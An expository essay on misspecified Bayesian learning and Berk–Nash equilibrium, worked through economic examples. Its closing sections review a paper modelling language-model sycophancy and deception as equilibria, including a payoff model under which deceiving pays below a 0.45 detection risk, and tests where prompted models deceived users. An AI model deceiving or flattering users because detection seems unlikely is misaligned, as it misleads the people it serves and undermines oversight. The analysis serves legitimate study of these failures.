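In their January 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo sketch a proof for data that are independent draws from a fixed distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood ratio between the truth and a model converges to the model's divergence. If a model's divergence exceeds the smallest divergence by ρ, its weight relative to the best model's shrinks roughly as exp(−ρt) after t observations.

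In one example, a coin is fair, but the agent considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as possible probabilities of heads. The Kullback–Leibler divergences from the true distribution to these four models are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, respectively, so the agent's belief settles on 0.6, the model with the smallest divergence.

If the agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75, the two models fit the fair coin equally well. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three and each tail divides them by three, so with equal initial weights, five more heads than tails makes the odds 243 to 1. The difference between heads and tails is a random walk without drift, so it eventually exceeds any size in either direction and keeps returning to zero. The agent therefore swings forever between being nearly certain of 0.25 and nearly certain of 0.75, whatever weights it started with. After 10,000 tosses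 the difference has a standard deviation of 100, so the agent is nearly always almost certain of one of the two wrong biases.

Models can also tie because they make the same predictions. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (Jin 2026) describes a worker whose career has stalled. One explanation is that she has no ability, in which case her circumstances don't matter. The other is that she has some ability and her circumstances exactly cancel it out. The first explanation requires one coincidence and the second requires two, so fewer parameter values near the second fit almost as well. As the number of observations n grows, the prior probability of these nearly fitting values shrinks as 1/√n for the first explanation and as 1/n for the second. The worker therefore comes to believe that she has no ability, whatever smooth prior she began with.

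### When actions shape the data

An agent that acts also influences what it observes, so the best-fitting model can depend on its behaviour. Let K(θ, a) be the divergence between the true results of action a and the results that model θ predicts, and let σ(a) be the share of periods in which the agent takes action a. Then σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief μ over the models such that:

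- every action with σ(a) > 0 maximizes expected payoff under μ, and
- μ puts all its weight on models that minimize Σ σ(a) · K(θ, a).

In games, each player has to meet both conditions given what the others do. An older concept, self-confirming equilibrium, lets players be wrong about actions nobody takes but requires their beliefs to match everything they observe. As Formenti points out, Berk–Nash equilibrium requires only the best fit their models allow, even if that fit is poor.

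Esponda and Pouzo's first example goes back to Yaw Nyarko (1991). A monopolist can charge 2 or 10. Sales average 34 at the low price and 2 at the high price, so the monopolist earns on average 68 at the low price and 20 at the high price. It assumes that average sales are α − β · price. The true values are α = 42 and β = 4, but it considers only values of α from 33 to 40 and of β from 3 to 3.5.

Neither price is stable by itself. If the monopolist always charges 2, its best-fitting model is α = 40 and β = 3. This model predicts sales of 10 and revenue of 100 at the high price, so the monopolist switches. If it always charges 10, all the best-fitting models predict revenue of at least 53 at the low price, so it switches back.

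In the only equilibrium, the monopolist believes that α = 40 and β = 10/3, so both prices appear to earn 66.7. Those values fit the data best when the monopolist charges 10 in 1/36 of periods. It never chooses at random. The data make the high price look better when its share of periods is below 1/36, and the low price look better when that share is above 1/36. The monopolist therefore keeps switching between the two prices, and the share converges to 1/36.

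The second example simplifies a model of overconfidence by Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack. A worker's average output is (ability + effort) × return. True ability and the true return are both 1, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2 and tries to learn the return. The worker's payoff is output minus a²/2, where a is effort, so the best effort equals the return, and the worker should choose 1.

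Suppose the worker starts with the correct return, keeps each effort level long enough to learn its average output, and then uses that average to choose again.

| Effort | Average output | Return the worker infers | True payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2/3 = 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.667 | 1.667 | 1.667/2.667 = 0.625 | 1.444 |
| 0.625 | 1.625 | 1.625/2.625 = 0.619 | 1.430 |
| 0.618 (equilibrium) | 1.618 | 0.618 | 1.427 |

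The worker blames the disappointing output on a low return, works less, and then sees output that seems to justify an even lower estimate. Each step of learning makes the worker worse off, and the process stops where a = (1 + a)/(2 + a), at 0.618.

### Where learning leads

Esponda and Pouzo's basic result is that if behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk–Nash equilibrium. An agent that settles on one action comes to believe the models that best fit that action's results, and if another action were better under those models, the agent would switch. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) extends the result to the frequency of actions, as with the monopolist, provided that any models tied for best fit agree about the results of the actions the agent takes. Neither result guarantees that behaviour converges or that learning can lead to every equilibrium.

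Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2020), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, narrow down which equilibrium actions can last. If several models fit an action's results equally well but predict different results, beliefs may swing between them, as they do with the two-bias coin. The action can then last only if it is optimal under each of those models. If an action is the only optimal one under every belief in the best-fitting models, an agent converges to it with probability arbitrarily close to one, provided its initial beliefs are close enough to those models. Only such actions have this property. If the agent thinks its actions don't affect outcomes, it has some chance of converging to such an action from any prior that rules out none of its models.

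Esponda and Pouzo have since introduced Berk–Nash rationalizability, which also covers behaviour that never settles. The procedure starts with all the actions and, in each round, keeps only those that are optimal under some best-fitting belief, where the data can come from any mixture of the actions left by the previous round. It ends when a round removes nothing. With probability one, every action the agent takes infinitely often is in the final set. Both of the monopolist's prices are in that set. For the worker, the first round leaves efforts between 0.5 and 1, the second leaves 0.6 to 0.667, and the third leaves 0.615 to 0.625. Only 0.618 remains after every round, so the worker is certain to converge to it.

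When learners can converge to several equilibria, the one they reach can depend on chance. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) analyses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a model at random from its current beliefs and takes the best action under that model. In one case with two actions, each action produces data that favour the model under which that action is best. The agent ends up at one of two Berk–Nash equilibria, each with a definite probability.

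The theory gets harder when today's action changes tomorrow's situation, as with savings. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, prove that steady states are still equilibria if the agent believes that the current situation doesn't affect the next one, if the data always single out one belief, or if every situation keeps recurring. If none of these conditions holds, the result can fail even for an agent whose models include the truth. Zhu and Han (2026), in *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, give methods for computing equilibria in such problems.

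### When a tiny error ruins learning

Small errors do little harm to the overconfident worker. If it believes its ability is 1.01, its effort settles at 0.995. Frick, Iijima and Ishii show in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (2023) that small errors don't always do so little harm.

In one example, an agent wants to know whether its ability is low or high, and its chance of success is ability × effort plus a base rate. Suppose low ability is 0.4, high ability is 0.8, and the agent's true ability is low. The base rate is 0.11, but the agent thinks it is 0.10. Effort is useful only for learning, so the agent exerts less as it grows more certain. At an effort of 0.02, the true chance of success is 0.118. The low-ability model predicts 0.108 and the high-ability model predicts 0.116, so the data favour high ability. An agent that is almost sure its ability is low therefore drifts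 away from that belief, while one that is almost sure its ability is high tends to remain so. A smaller error about the base rate only lowers the effort at which this begins. With several possible levels of ability, the agent ends up believing it has the highest one, whatever its true ability.

The definition of equilibrium doesn't show this. An agent that is certain makes no effort and learns nothing, so certainty of either ability level is a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

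Learning from other people can be just as fragile. Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2020), in *Misinterpreting Others and the Fragility of Social Learning*, study people who learn partly from the actions of others with different tastes. If they know how tastes vary in the population, they learn the truth. Even a slight mistake about this can do large long-run damage, because their updating gradually loses its connection with the truth. *Social Learning with Selective Sampling* (2026) gives a simple example. People choose in turn between two options, and a display shows earlier choices of the first option but never of the second. Everyone thinks the display shows every choice of the first option, but it omits each one with a small probability δ. When the previous person's choice is missing, the next person is therefore certain that the previous person chose the second option. Learning fails for every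 δ above zero, though it would succeed if people knew δ.

### Why doesn't the agent notice?

Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that their agents never question their models, and the obvious objection is that real people eventually would. They find the assumption natural for biases that people don't recognize in themselves, but less natural for people who know that their models are approximations.

Of the two agents, only the monopolist sees data that conflict with its model. The model correctly predicts average revenue of 66.7, but it also predicts sales of 6.7 at the high price, where they average 2. Since the monopolist assumes that sales have a standard deviation of 1, it should be astonished by sales in every period when it charges the high price. The worker's model correctly predicts an average output of 1.618 at an effort of 0.618, and the worker could discover the mistake only by trying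 other levels of effort. An agent like Lanzani's, whose doubts grow when its models fit badly, would come to distrust the monopolist's model but not the worker's.

*Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) identifies three criteria that economists have used to explain which errors persist: a model's fit, the payoffs people expect from it, and the payoffs they actually get. On the last criterion, both the monopolist and the worker should lose out to a competitor with a correct model.

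He and Libgober show that errors can survive this competition in games, because opponents react to them. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Two firms with correct models each produce 4 and earn 16. If a mistaken belief makes one of them produce 6, a correct rival that expects this produces only 3, and the mistaken firm earns 18. Believing that the outcome depends only on one's own strategy can have this kind of effect. People who make this error still learn from data, so it can commit them to different, useful behavior in each game, which a single fixed false belief may not do. He and Libgober also find errors that do badly while rare but well once common, because people who share the error generate data that lead them to more useful beliefs. These results help explain errors in strategic settings, but the worker has no opponent to influence.

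### Language models and "Epistemic Traps"

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply Berk–Nash rationalizability to language models. A response is an action, the feedback is its consequence, and the human labels or reward model that produce the feedback are the true process. The agent's models are its possible views of what earns approval.

They first analyse sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. Let p_S be the probability that agreeing earns approval and p_H the probability that correcting the user does. The agent assumes that these add up to 1, so that if agreeing earns approval with probability θ, correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees in a share π of cases, the best-fitting value is

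θ = π · p_S + (1 − π) · (1 − p_H),

and the agent prefers to agree when θ is above 1/2.

| Approval probabilities | This agent | An agent that knows both |
|---|---|---|
| p_H > 1/2 > p_S | Corrects | Corrects |
| p_S > 1/2 > p_H | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above 1/2 | Either habit sustains itself | Picks the higher |
| Both below 1/2 | Keeps switching | Picks the higher |

For example, if p_S = 0.6 and p_H = 0.9, an agent that always agrees infers θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, even though correcting users would earn far more approval. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with fluent falsehoods.

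In their model of deception, the payoff is 10 for honesty, 100 for successful deception and −100 for detected deception, so deception is worthwhile only if the risk of detection is below 0.45. The agent considers only detection risks within a fixed range. If the whole range lies below 0.45, the agent always deceives, however often it is caught. If the whole range lies above 0.45, the agent is always honest. If the range includes 0.45 and the true risk is above 0.45, honesty is an equilibrium, but deception is still rationalizable.

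Xu and colleagues tested both models on Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. In the sycophancy test, a user stated something false, and the language model chose whether to agree or correct the user, with the goal of maximizing a "User Satisfaction Score". The prompt contained the results of its last ten choices. The test included ten 50-step runs for each of 100 combinations of p_S and p_H. The results resembled the table above. The language models almost never agreed with the user in the first row, almost always agreed in the second, varied widely in the third and switched most in the fourth.

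In the deception test, prompts set the range of the agents' beliefs. Agents with an "overconfident" prompt deceived almost every time even when detection was certain, and agents with a "pessimistic" prompt almost never did even when there was no risk. A third group, whose prompt limited their estimates to between 0.10 and 0.60, deceived less as the risk rose, but often still deceived when it was above 0.45.

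I don't think these tests show that language models learn as the theory assumes. The overconfident prompt put the risk below 10% and added that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures", so that result mostly shows that the models follow instructions. The third group's behaviour is evidence against Bayesian learning. A Bayesian that kept deceiving would keep learning about the true risk and eventually stop for good, whereas a model that sees only its last ten steps can lose the evidence that made it stop. Deception is rationalizable here only because an agent that never deceives learns nothing about the risk.

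The sycophancy results are more interesting, but simpler explanations also fit them. A model that tends to repeat whatever just earned approval and switch after a failure would switch most when both probabilities are low. When both are high, a learner with good models can keep agreeing because it never tries the alternative. Xu and colleagues compare their agent with one that already knows both probabilities, which doesn't rule this out.

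They justify treating the prompt as the agent's beliefs by citing work that interprets learning from a prompt as approximately Bayesian. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that Bayesian forecasts must have when the order of the data doesn't matter, and found violations. Rationalizability doesn't strictly need Bayes' rule. It only requires that beliefs concentrate on the best-fitting models as data accumulate, but data can't accumulate in a ten-step memory. The tests also leave the language models' weights unchanged, so they don't show how training produces sycophancy.

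Xu and colleagues conclude that designers should restrict what an agent can believe instead of relying on rewards and penalties, but their own formula gives penalties a larger role. If the penalty for detection were above 800, honesty would be the better choice at a 10% risk of detection. Even an agent that can't believe the risk is higher than 10% would then learn to be honest, as long as the true risk was at least 10%.

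A different experiment could distinguish the theory from its rivals by showing a model 90 cases of agreement, 54 of which earned approval, and 10 corrections, 9 of which earned approval. An agent that assumes the approval probabilities for agreeing and correcting add up to 1 counts the 54 approved agreements and the one failed correction as evidence for agreeing. It infers that agreeing earns approval with probability θ = 0.55, so it agrees. A learner that estimates the two probabilities separately compares 60% for agreeing with 90% for correcting, so it corrects the user.
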